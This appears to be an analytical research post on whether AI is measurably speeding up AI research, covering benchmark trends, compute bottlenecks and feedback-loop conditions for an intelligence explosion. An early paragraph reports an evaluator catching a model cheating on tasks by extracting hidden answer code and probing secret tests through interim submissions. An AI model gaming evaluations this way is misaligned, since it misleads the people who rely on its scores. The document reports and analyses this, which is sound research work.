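The choice of tasks can change the apparent pace of progress by as much as AI help might. When METR switched to its expanded set of tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This made progress look about a quarter faster, roughly the effect of a progress multiplier of 1.6 by the earlier calculation. The new estimate lies within the old one's confidence interval, but the old estimate lies just outside the new one's.

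Cheating makes the newest scores even less reliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it hid code in its interim submissions to find out what the secret tests would check. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. At the recent pace, horizons would take at least 18 months to grow from 11.3 hours to more than 270. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

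The longer tasks that METR introduced in November raise the upper limit of what it can test, but Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

### How long a speed-up would take to stand out

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. But a progress multiplier of 1.2 would add only about 1.4 points a year, while revisions to the index have moved scores by up to a point, and each new leading model raises the top score by a point or more. One could reasonably require a score three points above the old trend before calling it an acceleration. METR's intervals for time horizons often span a factor of two in each direction, so there one could require a horizon twice as long as the old trend predicts.

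| Progress multiplier | Extra ECI points a year | Time until the index is 3 points above trend | Time until the horizon is twice the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 26 months | 48 months |
| 1.3 | 2.1 | 17 months | 32 months |
| 1.7 | 5.0 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 2 | 7.1 | 5 months | 10 months |

These times start when the faster progress first reaches the scores, so we have to add the seven-month delay. If AI had doubled the pace of algorithmic progress across the industry in January 2026, the index would show it clearly around January 2027. A multiplier of 1.2 from the same date would not stand out until autumn 2028. Detecting it might take longer, because estimates of the old slope differ by more than the gain to be detected. Averaging over many models would help, but it would not remove errors that all the models share.

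Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If that refers to the overall pace of progress, the gap would take 7 to 14 months, plus the delay, to reach three points. So in November 2026 readers could hardly have used the public index to distinguish Greenblatt's forecast from no speed-up.

The same uncertainty weakens the evidence for acceleration. METR estimated that the speed-up at Anthropic was about 2x, but Bot Mutiny reports that 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising. Access to internal models helped greatly by shortening the delay, but METR still relied on benchmarks. Anyone who dismisses a straight public trend as too noisy should be similarly cautious about the 1.9x figure.

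### What could hide or imitate a speed-up

The most important confounder is growth in training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, and estimates the ratio from OpenAI's models. On that assumption, if training compute grew threefold a year instead of 4.5-fold, a doubling time of four months would lengthen to about 5.5. Under the gentler calculation used earlier, in which algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the index would gain about 2.6 fewer points a year. Even this smaller loss is almost twice what a multiplier of 1.2 adds. AI could therefore be speeding up research while the public trend stayed straight or slowed. Faster compute growth could instead speed up the trend and be mistaken for a feedback loop. Outsiders, unlike METR at Anthropic, don't have the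 compute figures they would need to rule that out.

Changes in how fast reinforcement learning grows could look like a speed-up from automated research or hide one. While reinforcement learning used only a small part of the training budget, companies could increase it much faster than their total compute. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending. If that slowdown came just as AI began to help researchers, the two effects could cancel out.

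The safety incidents of summer 2026 also interrupted training. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned run had stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in September. At 15 points a year, a month with no progress would mean losing about 1.25 points, nearly as much as a multiplier of 1.2 would add in a year. The real loss was probably smaller, since research continued and the pauses covered only some of the training. Measured progress can also stall and then jump when a company skips a release and then publishes a better model, even if its research never changed pace.

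Saturated benchmarks tend to hide progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9 per cent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on the hacking test ExploitBench. On a test of a few dozen problems, 98 per cent means one failure, so a much better model could solve only one more. An index has to rely on the tests that remain difficult, and a few of those can move it a lot. The software around a model can also change its score greatly. The 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 came with software that OpenAI helped design, and the same model scored 62.7 per cent with the neutral version.

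Even with perfect data, whether a line is straight would depend partly on the scale. Someone could plot the exponential of the index, as Cunningham and colleagues do in their calculations. This would rank the models in the same order, but steady growth of 15 points a year would become a steeply rising curve. A straight ECI line therefore doesn't prove that research has kept the same pace in every sense that matters. The line is still informative, because the index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If compute keeps growing at a steady rate and the index bends upwards, something other than compute growth must be the cause.

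For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted its time-horizon measure much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. However, that period ended before AI gave researchers much help, so the result is only weak evidence about what happened next.

### When delay stops being an excuse

Delay only postpones a speed-up, so this defence gets weaker every quarter. Suppose AI began to speed up research across the industry in January 2026 and its contribution stayed constant. Given the delay and the table above, a public index still on its old trend in January 2027 would be evidence against a multiplier of 2. If the index stayed on that trend, it would also be evidence against 1.7 by March 2027 and against 1.3 by January 2028. These dates are rough, and a slowdown in compute could push them back. But anyone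 who still blamed delay in 2028 would have to claim that the large gains had only just begun, and so give up the claim that AI was already a great help in 2026.

Delay doesn't explain all the sceptical evidence either. Naam found slow growth at 80 per cent success in records of OpenAI's own research tasks, so the finding doesn't depend on a release or on METR's task set. OpenAI published its October results in November, so a seven-month delay can't account for the slow growth, though defenders of a fast takeoff can still dispute what the records measure.

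### Indicators that would move first

Earlier evidence of a speed-up has to come from the research process itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes fourteen metrics, several of which could change long before a new model comes out. Companies could use software to track how researchers divide their time between writing code, checking AI output and choosing experiments. They could report how much of their compute goes to running AI for their own staff, and how much of their research spending goes to compute rather than salaries. They could also list the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. Another metric compares people working with AI to AI working alone. If people stopped adding anything on a wide range of research tasks, full automation would be close, whatever the trend in capabilities looked like.

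None of these metrics is enough alone. Benchmarks of research skill give early warning, but Chan and colleagues note that they saturate quickly and leave out the ambiguity of real projects. Spending on AI could rise without a speed-up, because staff enjoy using agents or because a company overestimates their value. Another of the fourteen metrics is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score. It measures algorithmic progress directly, so changes in compute growth don't distort it, but outsiders can't calculate it well for recent models because they don't know how much compute those models took to train.

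This is one of the main data gaps that Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to fill. They also want companies to publish research spending broken down into staff, experiments and AI labour, along with the share of technical advances that AI produced. The most informative study would give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, but it would be expensive. A cheaper version would survey managers on how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. According to METR's notes on the paper, its researchers on the project consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop.

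The companies have begun to publish some of this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI report similar metrics, including productivity and the use of agents, but that neither has proposed a level at which these metrics would trigger limits. OpenAI's November data show that such indicators can move quickly. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at OpenAI's customer prices, up from $1,500 in September. By mid-October, over two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. These figures measure how much researchers use agents, and researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

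OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its compute. If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its people gets as much done as the full team without agents, the agents multiply its labour by about 1.7. By Greenblatt's formula, algorithmic progress would then be about 1.3 times as fast, and the compute answer gives about 1.2. Both estimates rest on staff opinion, and the headcount estimate is too high because a team that had to shrink would presumably keep its best people. Even if both estimates were right, the public index would take from a year and a half to more than two years to show the speed-up.

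## Does scarce compute explain the missing speed-up, and would it also prevent an explosion?

If OpenAI's staff judged both trades correctly, losing 30 per cent of the chips would hurt a team as much as losing 40 per cent of its people, so chips matter somewhat more to its progress than labour does. Defenders of a fast takeoff can also use this to argue that AI may already have made research labour much more plentiful while hardly speeding up progress, because there aren't enough chips to test the extra ideas.

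Full automation would give a company a vast number of AI researchers but the same data centres. If a shortage of experiment compute, the computation used to try out ideas, cancels most of the benefit of extra labour now, it might do the same then and prevent an explosion. Anyone who uses the shortage to explain the missing speed-up and still expects a fast takeoff needs a reason why chips would limit research less after full automation than they do today.

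### How well labour can replace compute

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. A company that wants the same amount of research at the lowest cost will then use σ per cent more compute per researcher. At σ = 0 it cannot adjust at all, because every experiment needs a fixed amount of labour and every hour of labour a fixed amount of computation. At a high σ it adjusts easily, for instance by running many rough experiments where it used to think hard about a few. (Tadepalli's σ, which appeared earlier, measures how well one research task can stand in for another. Tadepalli notes that experiment compute could hold back progress but leaves this out of his model, so his limits assume that chips never run short.)

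If σ stays the same however much of each input a company uses, research effort is

effort = (w·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where L is research labour and K is experiment compute, both relative to today, and w is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula turns into K^w × L^(1−w), which is the form Greenblatt used, with w at 0.45. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer input sets a ceiling.

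The table gives the effort that results from more labour when compute stays fixed and the two weights are equal.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| 4 times | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | unlimited | unlimited |

The columns barely differ in the top row, which is close to Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic in spring 2026. If algorithms contribute about 7.1 points a year to the Epoch index, an uplift of 1.6 adds 1.6 points a year at σ = 0.5 and 2.0 points at σ = 2. The two cases would take about eight years to differ by three points, the margin used earlier for a visible change. With a hundred times the labour, however, research goes twice as fast at σ = 0.5 and thirty times as fast at σ = 2.

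This is because, when labour grows by 1 per cent from today's level, effort grows by (1 − w) per cent whatever σ is. The effect of a small change in labour therefore depends on the weight w, while the effect of a large one depends mostly on the elasticity σ. Today's pace of progress is some evidence of how much compute matters now, but very little evidence of whether scarce compute would prevent an explosion.

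A fourfold uplift would separate the columns much faster, but only if we knew the uplift. Effort of 1.6 times today's level fits either an uplift of 4 at σ = 0.5 or an uplift of about 2.3 at σ = 2. Both uplifts are within the range of current estimates.

The bottom row shows that compute can be a bottleneck and still allow a large speed-up. At σ = 0.8 the inputs are complements and effort has a ceiling, but it is sixteen times today's level. If the pace is proportional to effort, a company near that ceiling would make sixteen years of algorithmic progress in one year, until the rising difficulty of new ideas slowed it down.

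### Whitfill and Wu's opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from data on headcount, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. They had 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that if companies used much more compute per employee when compute became cheaper relative to researchers, the two must be good substitutes.

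They fitted two models to the data. The simpler one treats research compute as a quantity of calculations and gives σ = 2.58. The other counts how many experiments near the size of the company's best model that compute could run, and gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

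The answers differ because calculations got much cheaper while the leading models got much bigger. The price of a single calculation fell relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if compute can substitute for researchers. But the price of a frontier-size experiment rose faster than wages, and companies kept paying for such experiments, as one would expect if researchers could not do without them.

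The prospects of an explosion depend almost entirely on this difference. If σ is above 1, the long-run condition for an explosion doesn't depend on chips, only on whether AI labour can outrun the rising difficulty of research. If σ is below 1, compute limits research effort, and progress can accelerate into an explosion only if each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI.

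They also varied the data and the method:

| Variation | σ, counting calculations | σ, counting frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but this understates the variation in the left-hand column. With different compute prices, that column's estimate falls slightly below 1, the point at which substitutes become complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of about 0.67, so it is also consistent with values below 1.

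The right-hand column is more stable but uses weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-size experiments constant for a decade, and they admit that it could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the estimate depends only on how headcount moved with wages and chip prices. Whitfill and Wu have since co-written a paper with Cunningham and colleagues that describes their findings as inconclusive.

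In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistical analysis of such data will not settle the matter. Economists built the usual models for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. After full automation it might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, and in these models such a jump produces almost instant progress. In reality even an endless supply of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. Like Cunningham and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill want companies to assign compute budgets to researchers at random. They also want companies to test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a few organisations could do a full-scale training run.

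Their appendix also shows how much recent research has relied on more chips. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two thirds, based on its share of research spending. If σ is 1, compute accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth in OpenAI's research effort, and with chips fixed, labour would have to grow about 33-fold a year to keep effort growing as fast. Full automation might provide one such jump, but a company would need another every year. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, with this weight, fixed compute cuts the returns to research effort by a factor of three, which brings all their estimates below the level needed for a self-sustaining loop.

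At σ = 1, the trades that OpenAI's staff would have accepted imply a weight on compute of about 0.59, the lower end of Ho and Whitfill's range of 0.59 to 0.75.

### Where the companies' compute goes

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite this figure along with estimates of similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the open model family OLMo 3. Experiments here include any training that did not directly shape a released model, such as failed runs and abandoned projects.

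By this estimate OpenAI used nine times as much compute for research as for final training, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a ratio of one third. The two figures differ by a factor of 27, perhaps partly because the sources define research differently. An error in Whitfill and Wu's ratio would affect their elasticity only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

Companies' heavy spending on experiments suggests that they find them hard to do without. It also means that using experiments better could free a lot of compute. If OpenAI could have learned the same from half as many experiments, it would have saved more than four times the compute of all its final training runs.

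Automated researchers compete with experiments for the same chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which reported the hundredfold rise in coding agents' share of the company's research compute, also reported that its staff's use of agents, measured in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), rose about 22-fold over the same six months. While researchers were testing GPT-5.6, the average active researcher's daily token output was more than twice the peak with GPT-5.5.

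The hundredfold rise suggests that experiments were not the only constraint, since OpenAI's managers evidently thought some extra labour was worth more than the experiments it displaced. But we can't estimate σ from it, because most of the rise reflects people adopting a new tool.

It is less clear how much more compute the agents could use well. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as quickly as possible. Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People keep finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence. If it is typical, a lack of good ideas limits present-day agents more than a lack of compute does.

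AI labour can also make a company's existing chips more productive. OpenAI describes demand for its models growing faster than its capacity, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several of the changes that now get more output from the same hardware. Whitfill and Wu mention a smaller case, in which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found algorithms that cut language models' training time by 1 per cent.

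### Gains that appear only at large scale

A shortage of chips could slow research even if researchers could run all the experiments they wanted, because some discoveries help only in very large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for a well-known estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, all the improvements they tested made training small models less than ten times more efficient.

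Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and got a 352-fold advantage for the transformer. They estimate that a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of its training data contributed another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and everything else they included only 2.6. Measured in logarithms, the transformer and the balancing rule, whose benefits both depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the gain they could reconstruct.

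If this pattern holds, a company with a fixed supply of chips can't get the part of each gain that appears only in bigger runs. It may also overlook valuable ideas because they look unremarkable in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

Their own models had at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than commercial models, so the 352-fold figure comes from a long extrapolation. They studied only pretraining up to 2023, which leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, the likely causes of the 2024 speed-up. They mention an estimate that reasoning models brought a gain equal to that from ten times the pretraining compute.

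Cunningham and colleagues accept that past gains favoured large scale, but suggest that researchers may instead have found algorithms that work best at that scale because their companies kept buying more chips and wanted ways to use them. A company with fixed compute would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. We can't tell from the historical record how well such a search would go, because no leading company has had to try it.

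### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

The same disagreement appears in an online exchange about the charts in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, several of which show Claude Mythos Preview far outperforming earlier models. Anthropic presented the charts as signs that AI is speeding up its own development, but a critic pointed out that they also measure how capable the models are. Mythos was probably trained with far more compute than its predecessors, which alone could explain why it was better, and automating coding does not bring a data centre online any sooner. On this reading, more compute, rather than AI speeding up its own development, produced a larger model, which caused a one-off jump from one plateau to another. The jump looks gradual only because people needed time to learn how to use the model.

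The reply was that more training compute may well explain why Mythos beat earlier models, but code can still replace compute. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given result roughly tenfold a year, so faster coders can achieve what would otherwise take more chips, except where a shortage of compute for experiments slows them.

Both sides overstate a valid point. The tenfold figure is hard to square with the Epoch index, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that part of the gain came from larger training runs. But a single step seems to explain Mythos better than it explains Anthropic's whole year. Merged code per person had more than doubled months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

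### Why compute might bind less later

Eth and Davidson's 2025 paper for Forethought gives several reasons why fixed chips might not stop AI researchers. One is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a model as large as GPT-3 could be trained on a laptop, every researcher could run experiments of that size. This helps only if experiments of that size remain informative. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms raise the effective compute for experiments and for the main training run equally, so the number of experiments near the frontier stays the same.

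Researchers can also extrapolate from small runs. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But a fixed ability to extrapolate multiplies the number of useful experiments only once. For that number to keep growing, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Extrapolation can also mislead. From 2020, the field followed a rule for balancing model size and data that was wrong partly because it was derived from small models. The rule was corrected in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues did detect the transformer's growing advantage with tiny models, though they already knew what to look for.

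The most promising reason is that AI might choose experiments better. Eth and Davidson expect abundant AI labour to remove bugs before a run starts, concentrate on the best ideas, stop a run as soon as its result is clear, and compare it with every earlier result. AI labour would then substitute for experiment compute. Today's agents mostly write code, which tends to create more things to test. So the same compute shortage could greatly limit AI that produces code but limit AI with excellent judgement much less.

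Evidence of such judgement is still limited, because in Anthropic's own comparison its models seldom improved on a researcher's next step when that step was already good.

Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to move towards methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and better software around a model. They mention fine-tuning too, but it has probably become less useful for getting around scarce compute since March 2025, because developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning. Large training runs take months, which could also slow the loop. They suggest splitting each gain in efficiency between larger models and shorter runs. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could make a run three times shorter and leave a factor of ten for a more capable model.

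They concede that these workarounds have drawbacks. The difficulty of finding improvements may also grow faster than it did in the past, because each increase in compute used to open up new easy discoveries, and fixed hardware would end that. For these reasons they halve their estimate of the returns to research effort, and the resulting range includes values above and below the threshold for an explosion.

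### Which versions allow a fast takeoff

A stricter compute limit better explains a straight trend but is harder to reconcile with a fast takeoff. If σ is close to zero, labour uplift has almost no effect on progress, now or later. AI would improve about as fast as companies added chips, and the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That would still be rapid progress, but the only way to accelerate it would be to speed up chip production, so defenders of a software intelligence explosion can't use this explanation for the missing speed-up.

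METR's results at Anthropic count against the strictest versions of the compute bottleneck. At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, unlimited AI labour could only double algorithmic progress on fixed chips. By Greenblatt's split between algorithms and training compute, the overall pace would then rise to at most 1.67 times its previous rate. METR's central estimate implies that AI has already raised it to about 1.7 times, though Anthropic's AI labour is far from unlimited. METR's lower estimate, which includes other companies' models, is about 1.3 times. That is compatible with σ = 0.5, so the argument depends on the higher figure.

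At σ around 1, a small speed-up now is compatible with a large one later, because a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort about tenfold if labour and compute have equal weight. With two thirds of the weight on compute, the same increase raises effort only 4.6 times, and a labour uplift of 1.6 speeds up algorithmic progress about 1.17 times. A fast takeoff is still possible in that case, but it needs higher returns to research than it would with equal weights.

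A fast takeoff is easiest to imagine if σ is well above 1, but an elasticity that high gives no special reason to expect a small speed-up today. A fourfold uplift would make algorithmic progress more than twice as fast, so anyone who holds this view has to attribute a straight trend to small uplift or to measures that are slow to register a speed-up, rather than to scarce chips.

The remaining version is that chips hold back research now and will do so less once AI has better judgement than the best human researchers. This explains why no speed-up is visible yet and leaves room for an explosion. It also predicts, perhaps wrongly, that AI companies will begin to learn more from each unit of experiment compute as their models improve, before the models do all of the research. If the models write ever more code but still choose experiments less well than good researchers do, the shortage will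 look permanent, and compute will still be scarce when research is fully automated.

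## Can the feedback stay weak for years and then become self-sustaining?

Defenders of a fast takeoff can concede that AI has barely sped up progress so far, and that no shortage of chips is hiding a larger effect. They can still expect one if the feedback becomes self-sustaining above a certain strength. Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized this argument by comparing self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction.

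### The chain-reaction comparison

When a uranium nucleus in a nuclear pile splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape or are absorbed by other material, and others split more nuclei. The average number of new splits that each split causes is called k. If k is 0.5, one split leads to one more on average before the chain dies out. At 0.9 it leads to nine more, and at 0.99 to ninety-nine. At 1.01 the number of splits grows by 1 per cent per generation until something stops it. Adding uranium to the pile raises k smoothly, and the metal itself does not change at k = 1, but above that point the reaction grows instead of dying out.

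On this comparison, AI's contribution to research can grow as gradually as the pile does, but the pace of progress need not grow in proportion. Years of weak feedback would therefore be little evidence of what slightly stronger feedback would do.

However, the number of splits rises steeply well before k reaches 1. Enrico Fermi's team, who built the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, measured neutrons as the pile grew and predicted which layer of uranium would make it critical. If AI research behaves like a pile, someone who measures the strength of the feedback should be able to tell when it is approaching the threshold.

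### The condition for a loop that sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues turn this idea into a condition that researchers can try to check. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without growth in people, chips or any other outside input.

The argument begins with the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, in which the existing level of algorithmic efficiency affects how quickly researchers make the next improvement. Earlier discoveries can speed up research by providing better tools, or slow it by using up the easy ideas. Let s be the percentage by which the rate of improvement changes when efficiency rises by 1 per cent and research effort stays the same. In traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, s is well below 1, so steady growth has needed more and more research effort.

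AI adds a second route from efficiency back to improvement. When efficiency rises by 1 per cent, the same training run produces a model whose capability is w per cent higher. Each extra per cent of capability raises research effort by v per cent, and each extra per cent of effort speeds up improvement by u per cent. Adding the two routes gives

loop strength = s + u × v × w

If the loop strength is above 1, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the yearly improvement by more than 1 per cent, so the growth rate rises too. Subtracting s from both sides of the condition and dividing by 1 − s gives

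u/(1 − s) × v × w > 1

The three factors are r, the returns to research effort; the response of research effort to capability; and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. Their product always crosses 1 at the same moment as the loop strength, but equals it only if s is zero. The calculations below treat the two as equal because s averages about −0.01 in the estimates that Chan and colleagues use.

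### Where the loop stands now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first factor, r, from growth rates. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips had all been growing about threefold a year, so the researchers set r at 1.

They define capability as the exponential of the Epoch index. A 1 per cent rise in effective compute adds about 0.065 index points, and so raises capability by about 6.5 per cent, which makes the third factor 6.5. Almost no direct evidence exists for the second factor, so they ask how large it would have to be:

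1 × v × 6.5 > 1, so v > 0.15

For the loop to sustain itself, research effort would have to rise by about 15 per cent for every index point. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent. If AI did not make engineers more productive then but made them four times as productive by spring 2026, as Anthropic's staff reported, productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point. At 15 per cent per point, it would have risen about ninefold.

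Even 9 per cent is a generous estimate. It assumes the staff survey is accurate, and it combines the uplift from Claude Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model. It also treats uplift to labour as uplift to all research, which the table corrects for with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour.

| Labour uplift since early 2025 | Rise per index point | Rise in research effort per point | Loop strength |
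|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt) | 3% | 1.5% | 0.10 |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 6% | 3% | 0.20 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | 5% | 0.31 |

The first two rows match Naam's claim that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

These numbers depend heavily on r. The calculation leaves out the compute companies use to run AI researchers, which grew very fast in 2026. Counting it would make research effort grow faster, push r below 1 and raise the bar. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year, as the newest estimate suggests, r is about 2.1 and the bar falls to 7 per cent per point. The fourfold figure would clear that bar if counted in full. However, the index has risen more slowly than this calculation implies, and lowering the third factor to fit the actual rise puts the bar at about 12 per cent.

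### Why the response is probably rising

Cunningham and colleagues do not expect the response to stay at its present level. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because GPT-2 could hardly help with research. An average over the period since early 2025 therefore probably understates how much the latest index points raise productivity.

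They also suggest a second estimate of the response, based on spending. A company that spends its money well will divide it among inputs according to what each adds, so if running AI researchers takes a tenth of the research budget, 1 per cent more AI labour should add about 0.1 per cent to research effort. Older data imply that one index point is worth roughly 15 to 35 per cent more AI researchers. At that budget share, each point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort.

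By this method, the response rises because companies spend a growing share of their budgets on AI labour. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used for AI labour grew a hundredfold in half a year. But to reach 15 per cent per point, AI labour would have to take at least half of all research spending, which puts the threshold a long way off. That result relies on an exchange rate between better models and more copies that dates from 2023 and combines studies of different tasks. The rate may be far too low for models that can do things no number of weaker copies could.

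Reports from Anthropic's staff suggest feedback much closer to the 15 per cent bar. Users of its most capable internal model put their uplift at about 12 times, against about six times for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The fourfold figure is for Mythos Preview, an older model. Taken at face value, this doubling clears the bar if the models gained fewer than five index points in between. Five points is about four months of progress at the industry's pace, or about two at Anthropic's recent pace. Nobody outside the company knows how many points the models gained, and both uplifts are self-reported.

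Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They cite the paper by Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their claim is not a second piece of evidence.

The analysis so far assumes a fixed supply of chips. In practice, revenue from better AI models buys more chips and data, and an extended version of the feedback model adds these loops to the software loop. A company could then pass the threshold while its software loop alone is still below 1, though building data centres takes longer than changing code.

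### Estimates of the returns to research

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* uses human population growth as an example of r above 1. More people had more ideas about farming, which made it possible to feed still more people. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million. The next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, bringing it to 6.4 billion in 2000. The example also shows that such a loop can end, because population growth has since slowed even though there are more people than ever.

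For AI, researchers have to infer r from the history of particular fields. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for three areas of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and Chan and colleagues rely on these. Tadepalli compares them with other published figures, including one by Ege Erdil and colleagues for computer chess and one by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden based on computer vision. The last column shows how much research effort would have to rise per index point under the condition above for each value of r.

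| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Rise needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 19% |
| Cost of running AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 14% |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 13% |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 12% |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 8% |

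Only the language-model estimate of r has a range entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues warn that such estimates might be too high, because compute grew quickly over the same years and some gains credited to better software may have come from bigger training runs. They also say the estimates might be too low, because most leave out improvements after pretraining and because a few much better researchers may be worth more than any number of average ones. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which could bias r in either direction.

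The estimates also measure training efficiency, which is the wrong kind for this purpose. More efficient training produces a better model with the same compute, but a company gets more AI researchers from its chips only if models need less compute to run. Nobody knows whether research effort has had the same returns for training models as for running them.

Chan and colleagues calculate that, if the central estimates are right, each doubling of software efficiency after full automation would take about 24 per cent less time than the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. At the value for chess, each doubling would instead take about 15 per cent longer than the last, and the feedback would not sustain itself.

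### Capability and efficiency have to improve together

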